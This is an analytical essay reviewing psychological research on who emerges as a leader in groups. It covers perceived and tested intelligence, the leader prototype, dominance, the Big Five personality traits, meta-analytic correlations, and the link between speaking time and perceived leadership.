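In nine of the samples that Judge, Colbert and Ilies pooled in 2004, researchers recorded how intelligent other people thought each participant was and compared this with emergence as a leader. The correlation was .60 after correction for unreliable measures, and .65 after correction for range restriction as well. For intelligence measured by written tests, the correlations were .19 and .25. The colleague others see as the more intelligent of two has about a 70 percent chance of also scoring higher on leader emergence, compared with about 56 percent for the colleague with the better test score.

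The .60 average comes from only nine samples, so it could be off by a little over .10 in either direction if the true correlations vary between settings as much as they did in the whole collection. But even .45 would be more than twice the correlation for tests, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

The .60 is harder to interpret. Groups may follow people who seem intelligent, and often misjudge who is. Or they may decide that someone is intelligent because that person has taken charge. Implicit leadership theory, the usual account of how people recognise leaders, predicts both.

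### The leader prototype

The theory borrows an idea from Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist who studied everyday categories in the 1970s. People usually sort things by comparing them with a typical case rather than by applying a definition, so a robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does. Leadership researchers proposed that people also have a mental image of a typical leader, called the leader prototype, and grant leadership to whoever resembles it.

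Suppose eight parents meet to plan a school fair, with no chair. One of them, Tom, thinks of leaders as decisive, organised and intelligent. Another, Maya, suggests splitting the work into stalls, food and publicity, and writes down who will do what. Tom sees this as organised and decisive. After a few such moments he classifies her as the leader, probably without putting it into words. He then assumes that she fits the rest of his prototype. If someone asks him a week later whether Maya is intelligent, he will probably say yes, even though drawing up a list is little evidence of great intelligence. He may even remember that she opened the meeting, although nobody did.

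The prototype of a leader varies by setting. According to *A Social Identity Theory of Leadership*, people have preconceptions about how leaders should behave both in general and in particular situations. A football coach who spoke like a bishop would not match what people expect of a coach.

Lord, Foti and De Vader (1984), in *A test of leadership categorization theory*, examined how people perceive 11 kinds of leaders, including military, political, educational and media leaders. Judge and his co-authors cite their finding that intelligence was typical of leaders in 10 of the 11 categories. Lord and colleagues also identified being decisive, informed, determined and verbally skilled as key qualities. Several of these are easier to observe in a short meeting than intelligence is, and people may assume that a fluent, decisive person is also intelligent.

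Intelligence has stayed on the list in later research. In 1994, Lynn Offermann, John Kennedy and Philip Wirtz reduced the attributes that people associate with leaders to eight groups: sensitivity, dedication, tyranny, charisma, attractiveness, masculinity, intelligence and strength. The inclusion of tyranny shows that the prototype covers the faults people associate with leaders as well as the qualities they want. Ten years later, Olga Epitropaki and Robin Martin shortened the list to six groups, kept intelligence, and found that employees' prototypes changed little over twelve months. More than two decades after the 1994 study, Offermann and Meredith Coats repeated it and found largely the same groups, with creativity added.

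The best evidence across cultures comes from GLOBE, a research programme that asked managers in 62 societies which attributes help or hinder an outstanding leader. "Intelligent" was among the 22 attributes that managers rated highly almost everywhere, while ratings of "ambitious" and "cautious" varied a good deal between societies. Because GLOBE asked about outstanding leaders, its results are closer to an ideal than to the picture of a leader Tom uses when he looks round the table.

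None of this work shows how much weight intelligence carries in an actual choice. Researchers have mostly scored how well a person fits the prototype overall, which treats every attribute as equally important. People may also treat intelligence as a minimum standard, so that anyone who seems reasonably bright passes and the choice then depends on something else. If a correlation of .60 reflects how groups choose, it is hard to reconcile with a low minimum standard.

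### What could produce a correlation of .60

If groups follow whoever seems clever, changing how clever a person seems should change their standing, even if their ability stays the same. Researchers could test this directly by picking one member of each group at random and falsely telling the others that this person got the top score on an intelligence test. If the chosen members became leaders more often, apparent intelligence would be a cause of leadership.

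*Appearances Really Count When Rising to the Top*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a similar experiment on apparent initiative by Gavin Kilduff and Adam Galinsky. Before a group task, they put some participants in a "promotion-focused" state of mind, concentrating on what they hoped to gain, and others in a "prevention-focused" one, concentrating on avoiding losses. The rest were put in neither. The groups then had 20 minutes to rank 13 things, such as employees and industry contacts, by importance. Promotion-focused members gained higher status, and their teammates rated them as more proactive. In follow-up experiments, people who had done a writing exercise that made them feel powerful or happy also gained status.

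The manipulations did not improve anyone's ability, so the extra status must have come from how these people behaved and how others saw them. However, psychologists have had trouble replicating many results that rely on short exercises of this kind, and looking eager is different from looking intelligent. The experiments modestly support the idea that an impression alone can raise a person's standing.

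Appointing leaders at random gives a cleaner test of the opposite order, in which people become leaders first and then gain a reputation for intelligence. In 1985, Ronald Humphrey randomly assigned people to be managers or clerks in a simulated office. After they had worked together, the clerks rated the managers as more intelligent than their fellow clerks, and as better leaders. Because he assigned the roles at random, the position itself must have produced the difference.

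Lord and his colleagues found a related effect in a series of experiments that began in the 1970s. People who believed that a team had performed well rated its leader as better at organising the work and looking after the members than people who believed it had performed badly. They seem to have inferred the leader's behaviour from the result. Researchers usually collect ratings after a group has finished its task, when everyone knows who took charge and often has a view on how well it went. Ratings of intelligence therefore probably include some credit for leading or for the group's success.

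Having the same people rate both intelligence and leadership may have inflated the 1986 average, and it could have inflated this one too. If the two ratings had nothing in common except how much the raters liked someone, liking would have to account for about 60 percent of the variance in each to produce a correlation of .60. That is a lot, but liking could easily account for part of the correlation.

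Averaging over several raters reduces the effect of one person's bias. Tom's fondness for Maya counts for less when seven people rate her, but averaging doesn't help if the whole group finds her charming. It would be better to ask half the group who is intelligent and the other half who led, or to bring in judges who see the participants in a different setting. The more the correlation dropped, the more of it would have come from using the same raters.

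*Investigating the role of personal attributes in leadership emergence* describes an experiment that measured leadership in two ways. Group members rated and ranked one another after each task, while trained observers coded what each person did and made their own rankings. Intelligence and dominance were consistently related to leadership on both measures, and members' perceptions were related to the behaviour the observers coded. So members' ratings of leadership reflect more than private likes and dislikes. But the observers coded leadership, not how clever people seemed, so the experiment can't show how much of the .60 comes from the same people rating both.

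### A model with perceived intelligence in the middle

Rubin, Bartels and Bommer (2002), in *Are leaders smarter or do they just seem that way?*, tested whether a person's traits affect leadership through perceived intelligence. They studied 347 business undergraduates at a large university in the American Midwest. For a course on organisational behaviour, the students took part in an assessment centre, a set of exercises in which assessors watch people do tasks like those of a job. Earlier research had linked both intelligence and self-monitoring to emerging as a leader. Rubin and colleagues explained these links by proposing that both traits make a person seem intellectually competent, and that others then treat this person as a leader.

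A variable in the middle of such a chain is a mediator. In the simplest version the chain has no side routes:

tested intelligence → perceived intelligence → emerging as leader

In that case, intelligence helps a person to lead only if others notice it. Rubin and colleagues found that their model fitted the data well and concluded that perceived intellectual competence might be an important mechanism. A good fit means that the observed correlations are close to those the model implies, so it doesn't rule out other models that imply similar correlations. A non-experimental study also can't show that the perception came before the leadership.

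The simple chain does make a prediction that can be compared with other evidence. If the relationships are linear and there are no side routes, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the two links:

r(tested, leader) = r(tested, perceived) × r(perceived, leader)

With the 2004 figures, .19 = r(tested, perceived) × .60, so tested and perceived intelligence should correlate at about .32. Suppose instead that people seem intelligent only because they lead:

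tested intelligence → emerging as leader → perceived intelligence

In that case, the correlation between tested and perceived intelligence should be .19 × .60, or about .11. How accurately people judge intelligence is therefore evidence about which account is closer to the truth.

### How well strangers judge intelligence

In 1993, the German psychologists Peter Borkenau and Anette Liebler had strangers watch short films of people reading a text aloud and judge how intelligent each reader was. When the films had sound, the judgements correlated at about .4 with the readers' intelligence test scores. The strangers got little useful information from the films without sound, so most of it presumably came from how people read and spoke.

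If a stranger's judgments of intelligence had a correlation of .4 with people's actual intelligence, the stranger would correctly pick the more intelligent of two random people about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. If the two people were 30 IQ points apart, roughly the gap between the average person and someone in the top 2 or 3 percent, the stranger would still be right only about 73 percent of the time.

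Nobody in those films led anyone, so the strangers can't have inferred intelligence from leadership. Their accuracy is close to the .32 needed if intelligence leads to leadership through perceived intelligence, and well above the .11 expected if people seemed intelligent only because they led. That counts against the idea that leadership alone makes people seem intelligent. But judging a reader on film differs from judging a teammate in an argument about a budget, and a teammate who talks a lot may be harder to judge accurately. The comparison also uses a corrected average from one set of studies and a raw figure from another, so only the rough size of the numbers matters.

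The arithmetic also shows how a group that cares a great deal about intelligence can end up with leaders who are only a little brighter than average. If a group ranked its members as leaders exactly by how intelligent they seemed, and judged intelligence as well as the strangers did, tested intelligence and leadership would still correlate at only .4. If seeming intelligent and leading correlated at .60 instead of perfectly, that figure would fall to .24, which is about what the meta-analysis found for intelligence tests.

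The .60 is probably inflated, because the same people rated both intelligence and leadership, and because people credit leaders with intelligence for leading. If the true effect of seeming intelligent were .40, perceived intelligence would account for only .16 of the correlation between test scores and leadership, and the rest would need another explanation. For example, an intelligent member may solve the group's problem, and the others may follow the solution without judging how intelligent that member is. Whether the effect is .60 or .40, the correlation for tests is modest largely because people recognise intelligence poorly, so it doesn't prove that they don't value it.

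### Dominant people and the first answer

If people recognise intelligence poorly, something else must be shaping their impressions. Anderson and Kilduff (2009), in *Why do dominant personalities attain influence in face-to-face groups?*, argued that dominance, measured as a personality trait, is one factor. They proposed that dominant people gain influence because they behave in ways that make them look competent, whether or not they are. Most theories of groups had held that being forceful is not enough to gain influence, and that a person needs to be better at the task.

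TIME's *Competence* (2009) describes their first experiment, in which 68 students worked in teams of four, each either all male or all female. The teams planned an imaginary environmental non-profit and competed for a $400 prize. Afterwards the members rated one another's influence and competence, and independent observers and the researchers rated them from video. All three groups gave the people who spoke up most the highest ratings for qualities such as general intelligence and being dependable and self-disciplined. Quieter members scored higher on "conventional and uncreative".

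Planning an organisation has no right answer, so the talkative members may really have been the most able. The second experiment therefore used mathematics. *Survival of the loudest* (Paton, 2009) reports that another 100 students, again in groups of four, competed for $400 by solving problems from the business school admission test. Before starting, they told the researchers, but not their teammates, their scores on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American university entrance test.

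Dominant students again got higher ratings for competence from all three kinds of judge, even after Anderson and Kilduff controlled for actual ability. The researchers also counted particular behaviours and found that dominant people did more of the things that signal competence, and that people who did more of these things got higher ratings. TIME reports that these behaviours included calling out an answer, but also agreeing with someone else's answer or offering a little relevant information.

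Anderson told a human resources website that students in the top quarter for dominance gave answers 63 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for those in the bottom quarter, although the two groups were equally competent. The people who emerged as leaders offered the most answers, but not the most correct ones. In 94 percent of cases, the team's final answer was the first one anyone suggested.

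The teams accepted the first answer 94 percent of the time, so a forceful student had little room to be more persuasive than a timid one. Dominant students probably gained influence by offering answers more often, which made them more likely to be first. Extraversion worked in much the same way in Prüfer's groups. Intelligence made a proposal slightly more likely to succeed there, perhaps because a formal vote on each answer gave members a reason to stop and think.

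The 94 percent figure alone doesn't show that people are too willing to follow underqualified bosses, though TIME presents it as evidence of that. If first answers were usually right, which is quite possible when students who are good at mathematics do mathematics problems, accepting them quickly would be a sensible way to win a race against other teams. The more telling result is that the teams rated their most vocal members as the best at mathematics when they weren't, even though those members had given enough wrong answers for the others to notice.

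Scientific American's *Confidence Wins over Smarts* also reports that the leaders' average SAT score was the same as everyone else's. With only 25 teams, this is weaker evidence against an effect of intelligence than it looks. If ability and leader emergence correlated at .25, leaders would score on average about a third of a standard deviation above their three teammates. A study of 25 leaders and 75 others would still find that the leaders scored no higher about one time in 14. Range restriction among students could lower the correlation to .15, which would raise that chance to about one in five.

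The case for dominance is stronger because it doesn't rest on a null result. The observers and researchers had no stake in the groups and hadn't worked with anyone in them, yet they formed the same impression as the teammates, so personal liking is an unlikely explanation. But they did see who got their way in each session, and a judge who watches a team repeatedly adopt one student's answers may conclude that the student is good at mathematics. The data therefore don't show whether seeming competent gave dominant students their influence or resulted from it.

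Dominance can also bring influence without any appearance of competence. Cheng et al. (2013) distinguish two ways of rising in a group. People with prestige gain influence because others respect their skill and choose to defer to them. People who use dominance, as the paper defines it, get their way by making others afraid to cross them. This is narrower than the assertiveness that personality questionnaires measure. Both were associated with greater influence, as measured by teammates' ratings, outside observers' ratings and the group's actual decisions. If fear works by itself, some forceful people would lead even in a group that knew exactly how able everyone was, so judging intelligence better would not always put the most intelligent member in charge.

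### Whether a wrong impression lasts

Most of these groups existed for an hour or less, and teammates who work together for months have more chances to judge each other's ability. Delroy Paulhus tested this in 1998 with student groups that met for seven weeks. After the first meeting, people with an inflated view of themselves struck the others as competent and agreeable, but by the end the others rated them unfavourably.

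By contrast, three later studies of pairs and groups, in the laboratory and outside it, found that people who overestimated their own ability gained higher status because others wrongly saw them as more competent. One was an experiment that manipulated confidence, so the confidence came before the status. Another followed people over time and found that the advantage lasted. These findings are compatible with Paulhus's if people with inflated views of themselves lose goodwill by boasting, while people who sincerely overrate their ability continue to seem competent, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

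Early judgments may affect a group's ranking even after members have shown their competence. Paunova describes a computer simulation by Freda Lynn and colleagues (2009) of how a ranking develops in thousands of small groups. In the first round, before anyone had shown any competence, members judged one another by chance or by irrelevant characteristics. In the next nineteen rounds, only competence earned status, but the final rankings still showed the bias from the first round.

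A simulation shows only what follows from its own rules, and real groups can do things that simulated ones can't, such as dismissing a member. But the result can arise even if everyone in the group cares about ability. Paunova connects it with research on real hierarchies, where judgements that people form within seconds also have lasting effects. If so, whoever seems cleverest in the first few minutes keeps much of the advantage while the group slowly learns who is actually cleverest.

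## Extraversion, dominance and the other personality traits

In Anderson and Kilduff's two experiments, dominant students gained influence without being more able than their teammates. But the experiments involved only 168 students, too few to show how much personality matters in general or whether it matters more than intelligence. *Personality and leadership: a qualitative and quantitative review* (Judge, Bono and colleagues, 2002) had already pooled 222 correlations from 73 samples.

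The variety of questionnaires had hampered earlier reviewers, so Judge, Bono and colleagues sorted the measures into the Big Five. Scales called "anxiety" and "maladjustment", for example, could then both count as neuroticism. After correcting for unreliable measures, they found correlations with leadership of .31 for extraversion, .28 for conscientiousness, .24 for openness, −.24 for neuroticism and .08 for agreeableness.

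The best weighted combination of all five traits has a correlation of .48 with leadership (the multiple correlation). If we chose whichever of two people had the better combined score, we would pick the one who ranks higher on leadership about 66 percent of the time. Personality as a whole therefore predicts leadership much better than intelligence does, although this comparison favors personality because it uses five scores against one.

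For every trait except agreeableness, more than 90 percent of the individual correlations had the same sign. Extraversion was the most consistent of the five traits across settings and measures of leadership. These results are hard to reconcile with the mid-century view that the traits associated with leadership depend only on the setting.

### The traits side by side

The overall averages combine emerging as a leader with leading well. The table separates them and adds the 2004 estimates for intelligence from Judge, Colbert and Ilies. All the correlations are corrected for unreliable measures but not for range restriction. Emotional stability is neuroticism with the sign reversed.

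| Trait | Samples for emergence (k) | Correlation with emergence | Chance that the higher scorer of two people emerges more strongly | Correlation with effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 37 | .33 | 61% | .24 |
| Conscientiousness | 17 | .33 | 61% | .16 |
| Openness | 20 | .24 | 58% | .24 |
| Emotional stability | 30 | .24 | 58% | .22 |
| Intelligence (written tests) | 65 | .19 | 56% | .15 |
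| Agreeableness | 23 | .05 | 52% | .21 |

Some of these differences are too small to be reliable. If the true correlation for each trait varies between settings about as much as it does for intelligence, with a standard deviation of about .17, the average could easily be off by .06 for extraversion and by .08 for conscientiousness, which has fewer samples. Extraversion's lead of .14 over intelligence is about twice its margin of error. Conscientiousness's lead also exceeds its margin, but by less. Openness and emotional stability are only .05 ahead of intelligence, which is within the margin of error. Agreeableness clearly has the lowest correlation.

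The comparison probably also overstates personality's advantage a little. Universities and employers select people for ability more than for extraversion, so the samples probably have a more restricted range of intelligence than of personality. Correcting for this raises the correlation for intelligence to .25 and shrinks its gap to extraversion to .08, if the figure for extraversion is unchanged. Extraversion is therefore probably still the stronger predictor in the general population, but not by much.

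Extraversion's correlation of .33 with leader emergence is strong by the standards of research on individual differences. Amari (2023), in *When Do Effect Sizes Actually Capture Effects?*, cites benchmarks that Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai drew from more than 700 pooled correlations between measures of individual differences. They suggested calling .10 small, .20 moderate and .30 large, and fewer than 3 percent of the correlations they collected reached .50. Intelligence is close to a moderate predictor by the same benchmarks.

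### What intelligence adds to personality

The traits may be correlated with each other, so the correlations in the table can't simply be added up. If intelligent people were usually extraverted, for example, groups might pick them for their extraversion, and intelligence would have no effect of its own.

DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011), in *Trait and Behavioral Theories of Leadership*, collected the correlations among these traits from earlier meta-analyses. Intelligence is almost unrelated to extraversion (.02), conscientiousness (−.04), agreeableness (.00) and emotional stability (.09). It correlates noticeably only with openness (.22), perhaps because curious people learn more, or because able people enjoy ideas more.

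With these overlaps, we can estimate what each trait contributes when the other five stay the same. The weights below show how many standard deviations someone's leadership score should rise for each standard deviation they gain on one trait:

| Trait | Weight for emergence | Weight for effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .35 | .11 |
| Extraversion | .31 | .17 |
| Intelligence | .16 | .11 |
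| Openness | .15 | .16 |
| Emotional stability | .09 | .10 |
| Agreeableness | −.14 | .11 |

These are rough calculations that combine averages from different sets of studies, so any weight could be wrong by .05 or more. They also treat conscientiousness as unrelated to extraversion and to openness, because the values that DeRue and colleagues list for those two pairs are the same as the values for intelligence, including the number of participants, which looks like a copying error.

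Intelligence keeps most of its predictive power after controlling for personality. Its weight for emergence is .16, compared with a plain correlation of .19, so groups are not just picking intelligent people for their personality. But someone would need to be about 2σ (30 IQ points) more intelligent to have the same expected advantage as someone 1σ more extraverted. If we use the estimated correlation for an unselected population (.25), the weight for intelligence rises to .22, and the equivalent difference falls to about 21 IQ points.

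Because the two traits are nearly independent, their advantages add up. Someone one standard deviation above average in both, and average in everything else, should be nearly half a standard deviation above average in leader emergence. About one person in forty scores at least that high on both.

The Big Five alone have a multiple correlation of .53 with leader emergence, and adding intelligence raises it to about .55. The gain looks small partly because intelligence is added last, and partly because a multiple correlation is the square root of the variance explained, so a new predictor raises it less when it is already high. Intelligence's regression weight of .16 is a better guide to how much difference it makes for a person.

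Agreeableness has a correlation of about zero with leader emergence, but its regression weight is negative when the other traits are included. Agreeable people tend to be somewhat more conscientious, extraverted and calm than others, which should help them emerge as leaders. Since they emerge no more often than other people, something about agreeableness must be holding them back. The usual explanation is that they comply with others and don't push themselves forward.

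### Dominance and sociability

Extraversion includes several tendencies, and a person who loves parties may hate giving orders. Judge, Bono and colleagues therefore also analysed dominance and sociability separately, and both predicted leadership better than extraversion as a whole. The corrected correlation was .37 for each, based on 31 samples for dominance and 19 for sociability. These figures combine emergence and effectiveness, so they should be compared with the combined figure of .31 for extraversion, not the .33 for emergence alone.

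The advantage of .06 is about the size one would expect from chance differences between the sets of studies. But if dominance and sociability each correlate .37 with leadership, a score that adds the two together must correlate at least .37 with it, however much they overlap, and .52 if they are unrelated to each other. Extraversion scales correlate only .31 with it, so either they also measure things that don't help people lead, such as cheerfulness or a taste for excitement, or the studies differed in some other way.

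In Mann's old data, only 71 percent of the significant results for dominance were positive. The average correlation of .37 across 31 samples makes it unlikely that the relationship between dominance and leadership often reverses, and more likely that some of the early questionnaires were poor.

Dominance questionnaires have a weakness that intelligence tests don't. They typically ask whether a person likes to take charge or finds it easy to direct others. Someone who has often been a team captain or class representative will say yes, partly because of that experience. The questionnaire therefore partly measures past leadership, and the correlation partly reflects the fact that people who have led before tend to lead again. That may be useful to an employer, but it does less to explain why they lead.

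Amari makes this point more generally and thinks researchers should not even call such correlations "effect sizes". This seems right for personality and leader emergence, but the correlations can still help with prediction. We can guess who will lead a group of strangers next week without knowing whether dominance or a history of leading is responsible.

### Personality in leaderless groups

The 2002 collection covers many kinds of leadership, while Ensari and colleagues restricted theirs to leaderless group discussions. Extraversion and authoritarian personality stood out there, as extraversion had in the earlier collection. Authoritarian personality is an old construct that combines respect for established authority with a readiness to be strict with people lower down. Conscientiousness, openness, intelligence and masculinity also predicted emergence, while agreeableness and femininity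 did not.

The clearest difference from 2002 is in neuroticism. Ensari and colleagues found an average of about −.08, just short of statistical significance, while Judge, Bono and colleagues found −.24 for emergence. Corrections for unreliable measures may explain part of the gap, but they usually raise these correlations by less than half, which would bring −.08 to about −.12 at most. The remaining difference could mean that an hour's discussion is too short or too harmless for anxiety to show. A worker who panics under pressure may stay calm in a meeting about an imaginary budget, but colleagues who see him every day will know that he panics.

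The result for authoritarian personality is harder to draw conclusions from. The 45 studies cover many characteristics, so each has few studies behind it on average. Many psychologists studied authoritarianism in the 1950s, when student groups may have responded to strictness differently from groups today. Unlike extraversion, authoritarianism doesn't have support from both meta-analyses.

A 2023 meta-analysis of 55 samples also links self-monitoring to emerging as a leader, but self-monitoring barely predicts leadership when subordinates do the rating.

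### Why extraverts emerge

Being inclined to talk to people is different from being good at it. *Inclined but less skilled?* (2022) uses this distinction to challenge the obvious explanation for why extraverts emerge as leaders, that they communicate well. Part of its aim is to explain why single studies of extraversion and emergence give such inconsistent results. Prüfer's extraverted students fit the distinction, since they proposed more answers than the others but were no better at getting them accepted.

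If extraverts gain leadership mostly by putting themselves forward, some of their followers may later change their minds. *Revisiting Extraversion and Leadership Emergence* examines this using networks in which each person names the people they regard as leaders, and tracks who starts and stops following an extravert over time. It proposes that extraverts remain informal leaders but that their followers change a good deal, as some people stop seeing them as leaders. For example, an extravert could have five followers in January and five in June, with only two people in both groups. A study that only counted followers, even at both times, would miss this turnover.

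This affects how we read the .33 correlation between extraversion and leader emergence. Nearly all studies of emergence measure people's standing in a group at one time, often after a first meeting, when a talent for making contact should help most. If extraverts have to keep replacing followers, they may do worse in groups that can't bring in new people, such as small firms or ships' crews.

### Winning leadership and leading well

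In the first table, some traits correlate differently with emerging as a leader than with being an effective one. Conscientiousness has a correlation of .33 with emergence but only .16 with effectiveness. Agreeableness rises from .05 to .21 and extraversion falls from .33 to .24, while openness and emotional stability hardly change. The contrast is sharper in the weights, which allow for the overlaps between traits. The six weights for effectiveness all lie between .10 and .17, so no trait dominates, and agreeableness predicts effectiveness as well as conscientiousness or intelligence does.

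The reason is probably that becoming a leader and leading well require different behavior. To emerge as a leader, a person has to get noticed and must sometimes override other people, and an agreeable person will often let someone else speak. Once in charge, leaders no longer need to compete for a chance to speak, and their staff care more about whether they listen and treat people fairly.

Javalagi and colleagues tested part of this explanation by examining what leaders do. Researchers distinguish *consideration*, which means showing concern and respect for group members, from *initiating structure*, which means assigning roles and setting standards. Extraversion and agreeableness had their influence through consideration, while conscientiousness, extraversion and openness had theirs through initiating structure. So extraverts seem to benefit from both kinds of behavior, and agreeable leaders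 only from consideration.

The newer meta-analysis extends the one from 2002 and has the largest database on the subject, with 120 samples on leader emergence and 116 on leader effectiveness, compared with 73 in total in 2002. It also examines in which cultures personality predicts leadership best.

The Big Five, and especially extraversion and agreeableness, predicted leaders' effectiveness more strongly in collectivist societies, where people value interdependence with their group. The researchers had expected this because groups in such societies should need more social coordination. This is plausible, but collectivist countries also differ from others in wealth, in typical industries and probably in how freely people criticise their boss, and it is hard to separate these factors by comparing countries. The finding is also only about effectiveness, so it doesn't show that an extravert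 in Indonesia is more likely to become a leader than an extravert in the Netherlands.

They also found that honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness and modesty, predicted effectiveness even after accounting for the Big Five. *Narcissism and Leadership* (2015) reports that narcissists are more likely to emerge as leaders, which their extraversion can explain, but are no more effective overall than other people. These results suggest that groups often fail to screen out arrogant people and sometimes reward them.

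### Ratings of leaders and results of groups

Most measures of leader effectiveness are also ratings, so raters who compare leaders with a mental prototype may rate extraverts highly for fitting it. Evidence that extraverted leaders' groups also perform better would be more convincing.

DeRue and colleagues compared the two criteria. They used relative weights, a method that divides the variance explained by a set of overlapping predictors among the individual predictors, so that the shares add up to 100 percent. The traits were gender, intelligence and the Big Five:

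| Trait | Share of explained variance in rated effectiveness | Share of explained variance in group performance |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 35% | 0.3% |
| Conscientiousness | 27% | 62% |
| Emotional stability | 14% | 8% (higher scorers did worse) |
| Openness | 13% | 7% |
| Intelligence | 8% | 1.5% |
| Agreeableness | 1% | 22% |
| All traits, share of total variance | 22% | 14% |

If the results are taken at face value, extraversion is the most important trait for how people rate a leader but has no effect on what the group achieves. Conscientiousness is important for both, and agreeableness helps the group but doesn't improve the leader's ratings.

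Both columns have problems, though. The correlations that DeRue and colleagues used for the Big Five and rated effectiveness (.31, .28, .24, .24 and .08) are exactly the 2002 averages for all leadership, including emergence. The figure for extraversion rests on 63 samples, whereas Judge, Bono and colleagues had only 23 on effectiveness. DeRue and colleagues describe their figures as an update of the 2002 analysis, and they appear to have updated the combined averages by mistake. The first column therefore partly describes who emerges as a leader, which helps explain why extraversion and conscientiousness come out so far ahead. With the correlations for effectiveness alone, the traits' weights are much closer together, as shown earlier, and the six traits explain about 16 percent of the variance.

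The second column depends on very little data. DeRue and colleagues had three studies of extraversion and group performance, with 135 participants in total, two studies of agreeableness with 84, and one of emotional stability with 50. The correlation for extraversion was .00, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −.17 to .17. That interval is too wide to rule out an effect of extraverted leaders on group performance, but even its upper end is only about half of the .33 for emergence. So extraversion almost certainly predicts who becomes a leader better than it predicts how well the group performs, at least in groups like these.

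The evidence on intelligence is harder to interpret. DeRue and colleagues found a correlation of .04 between a leader's intelligence and group performance, with an interval from −.07 to .16, from six studies with 291 participants. Judge, Colbert and Ilies found a correlation of .25 between intelligence and leader effectiveness judged by results, from 14 samples. The two meta-analyses may have counted different things as results, and a few unusual studies could have skewed either estimate. The larger set deserves more weight, but the .04 is a reason for caution about claiming that groups would do better if they chose more intelligent leaders.

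### Traits and skills

The characteristics in these tables are all stable, and most are hard to change. Hoffman, Woehr and colleagues (2011), in *Great man or great myth?*, asked whether learnable skills matter more. They pooled studies relating 25 individual differences to leaders' effectiveness, not their emergence. Some were lasting traits, such as dominance, energy, creativity and honesty, and the others were skills and knowledge, such as speaking, writing, decision making and handling people.

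Traits and skills predicted leaders' performance about equally well, with average correlations of .27 for traits and .26 for skills. Many theories of leadership predict a stronger correlation for skills, because traits can affect performance only through what a leader does, and skills are more closely tied to that behavior. Extraversion, for instance, might help a manager only if it has made her good at running meetings. The theories seem to be wrong about the size of the difference, or the measures of skill are too crude to show it.

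The traits that consistently predicted effectiveness included dominance, achievement motivation, self-confidence and charisma, but not intelligence. Charisma should probably not count as a trait in the same sense, since researchers usually measure it by asking followers, who may call a boss charismatic because the team is doing well. Perceived intelligence has the same problem. In earlier meta-analyses, the correlation between charisma and effectiveness was often above .50, far higher than for any questionnaire that leaders fill in about themselves.

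Dominance, by contrast, correlates with both emerging as a leader and being an effective one, so groups that follow dominant people aren't simply making a mistake. But Hoffman and colleagues found that the correlations with effectiveness depended on the leader's level in the organisation, the type of organisation and how researchers measured traits and effectiveness. Dominance may therefore not predict effectiveness equally well for a sergeant and a head of research, even if it helped both get their jobs.

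## Speaking time and the babble hypothesis

Extraverts and dominant people tend to talk more than others, which a group can observe more directly than personality. These traits may therefore predict leadership mainly because they make people talkative. The babble hypothesis is the stronger claim that whom a group sees as its leader depends more on how much people speak than on what they say.

Researchers have defended a strong and a weak form of the babble hypothesis. Suppose Priya and Jonas each talk for twelve minutes of an hour-long meeting. Priya solves the group's problem, and Jonas mostly repeats the agenda. In the strong form, only the amount of talking counts, so the others should rate the two equally as leaders. In the weak form, Priya can be rated above Jonas, but each of them would have received a higher rating after three more minutes of similar remarks.

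A high correlation between talking and leading isn't enough to establish either the weak or the strong form of the hypothesis. Able people may talk more because they have more to contribute, in which case speaking time is a proxy for the quality of what they say. Supporting the weak form requires showing that talking still matters among equally able people. The strong form also requires showing that the quality of the remarks makes no difference, which is much harder.

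### The size of the association

Researchers found the association early and have replicated it many times. *Status Characteristics and Participation in Small Groups* (Garnett, 1989) reviews the older work, including Bernard Bass's studies of leaderless group discussions around 1950. Time spent talking correlated between .65 and .96 with people's rated success as leader, so at the top of that range it predicted the ratings almost perfectly.

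In 1979, R. Timothy Stein and Tamar Heller averaged the published correlations between participation and leadership and got about .65. If that is right, the more talkative of two people has about a 73 percent chance of also ranking higher as a leader, compared with 61 percent for the more extraverted and 56 percent for the one with the higher intelligence score. Brian Mullen, Eduardo Salas and James Driskell pooled the research again in 1989 and confirmed the association. Of everything measured in these groups, only perceived intelligence has a similarly strong correlation with leadership, at about .60.

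Speaking time and perceived contribution may be closely connected. Garnett cites Robert Bales's finding that group members credited the person who talked most with contributing most to the solution. In a 1948 study by Norfleet, members' rank in participation correlated about .95 with their rank in productivity as judged by the other members.

Part of the association is nearly true by definition, because people lead a discussion by talking. MacLaren (2021), in *Speaking Time and Leadership*, gives the example of someone who calls a meeting to order, sums up the discussion so far, asks and answers questions, and hands out tasks at the end. That person will probably have spoken more than anyone else, and it would be odd to say that the group mistook talk for leadership. In the early studies Garnett reviewed, task leaders likewise spent much of their time giving suggestions and opinions and asking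 for other people's.

Group members also differ greatly in how much they talk, which makes them easy for the group to tell apart. Fred Strodtbeck and his colleagues studied juries of twelve and found that in 82 percent of them, the three most active jurors did at least half the talking, compared with the quarter they would have done in an even split. The foreman alone did about a quarter of the talking, three times an even share.

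But each jury had chosen its foreman at the start, and his job was to run the discussion. So the foremen may have talked a lot because they were leaders. Any correlation between talking and leadership in an observational study is open to the same doubt.

### Experiments on quantity and quality

In an experiment published in 1965, Alex Bavelas, Albert Hastorf and two colleagues tried to change who spoke in group discussions. Groups of four men discussed problems in human relations over three sessions. After the first session, the researchers picked one man in each group who had said little and whom the others had ranked low as a leader. In the second session, each man had a green light and a red light that only he could see. Green meant that he was helping the discussion, and red meant that he was hindering it. The researchers used green lights to encourage the chosen man when he spoke up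 and red lights to discourage the others.

The targets talked more, and the others then ranked them higher as leaders. The targets kept some of this gain in the third session, when the researchers no longer used the lights. So a quiet person can rise in a group without becoming any more able, which is good evidence that standing isn't fixed by lasting traits.

The experiment is weaker evidence that talking itself caused the effect, because the lights also changed what each man thought of his own contributions. A man who has seen a red light three times may conclude that his ideas are bad and defer to whoever is still speaking, and the target may have spoken more confidently as well as for longer. Garnett concludes from the experiment that the duration of speech mattered more than its quality, but the researchers didn't vary quality separately, so the experiment can't support that comparison.

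In a 1975 experiment, Robert Sorrentino and Robert Boutillier placed an actor in problem-solving groups and separately varied how much he talked and whether his remarks were helpful or poor. Group members rated him higher on leadership ability when he talked a lot, whether or not his remarks were any good. The quality of his remarks affected how competent and influential they thought he was, and how much they thought he had contributed.

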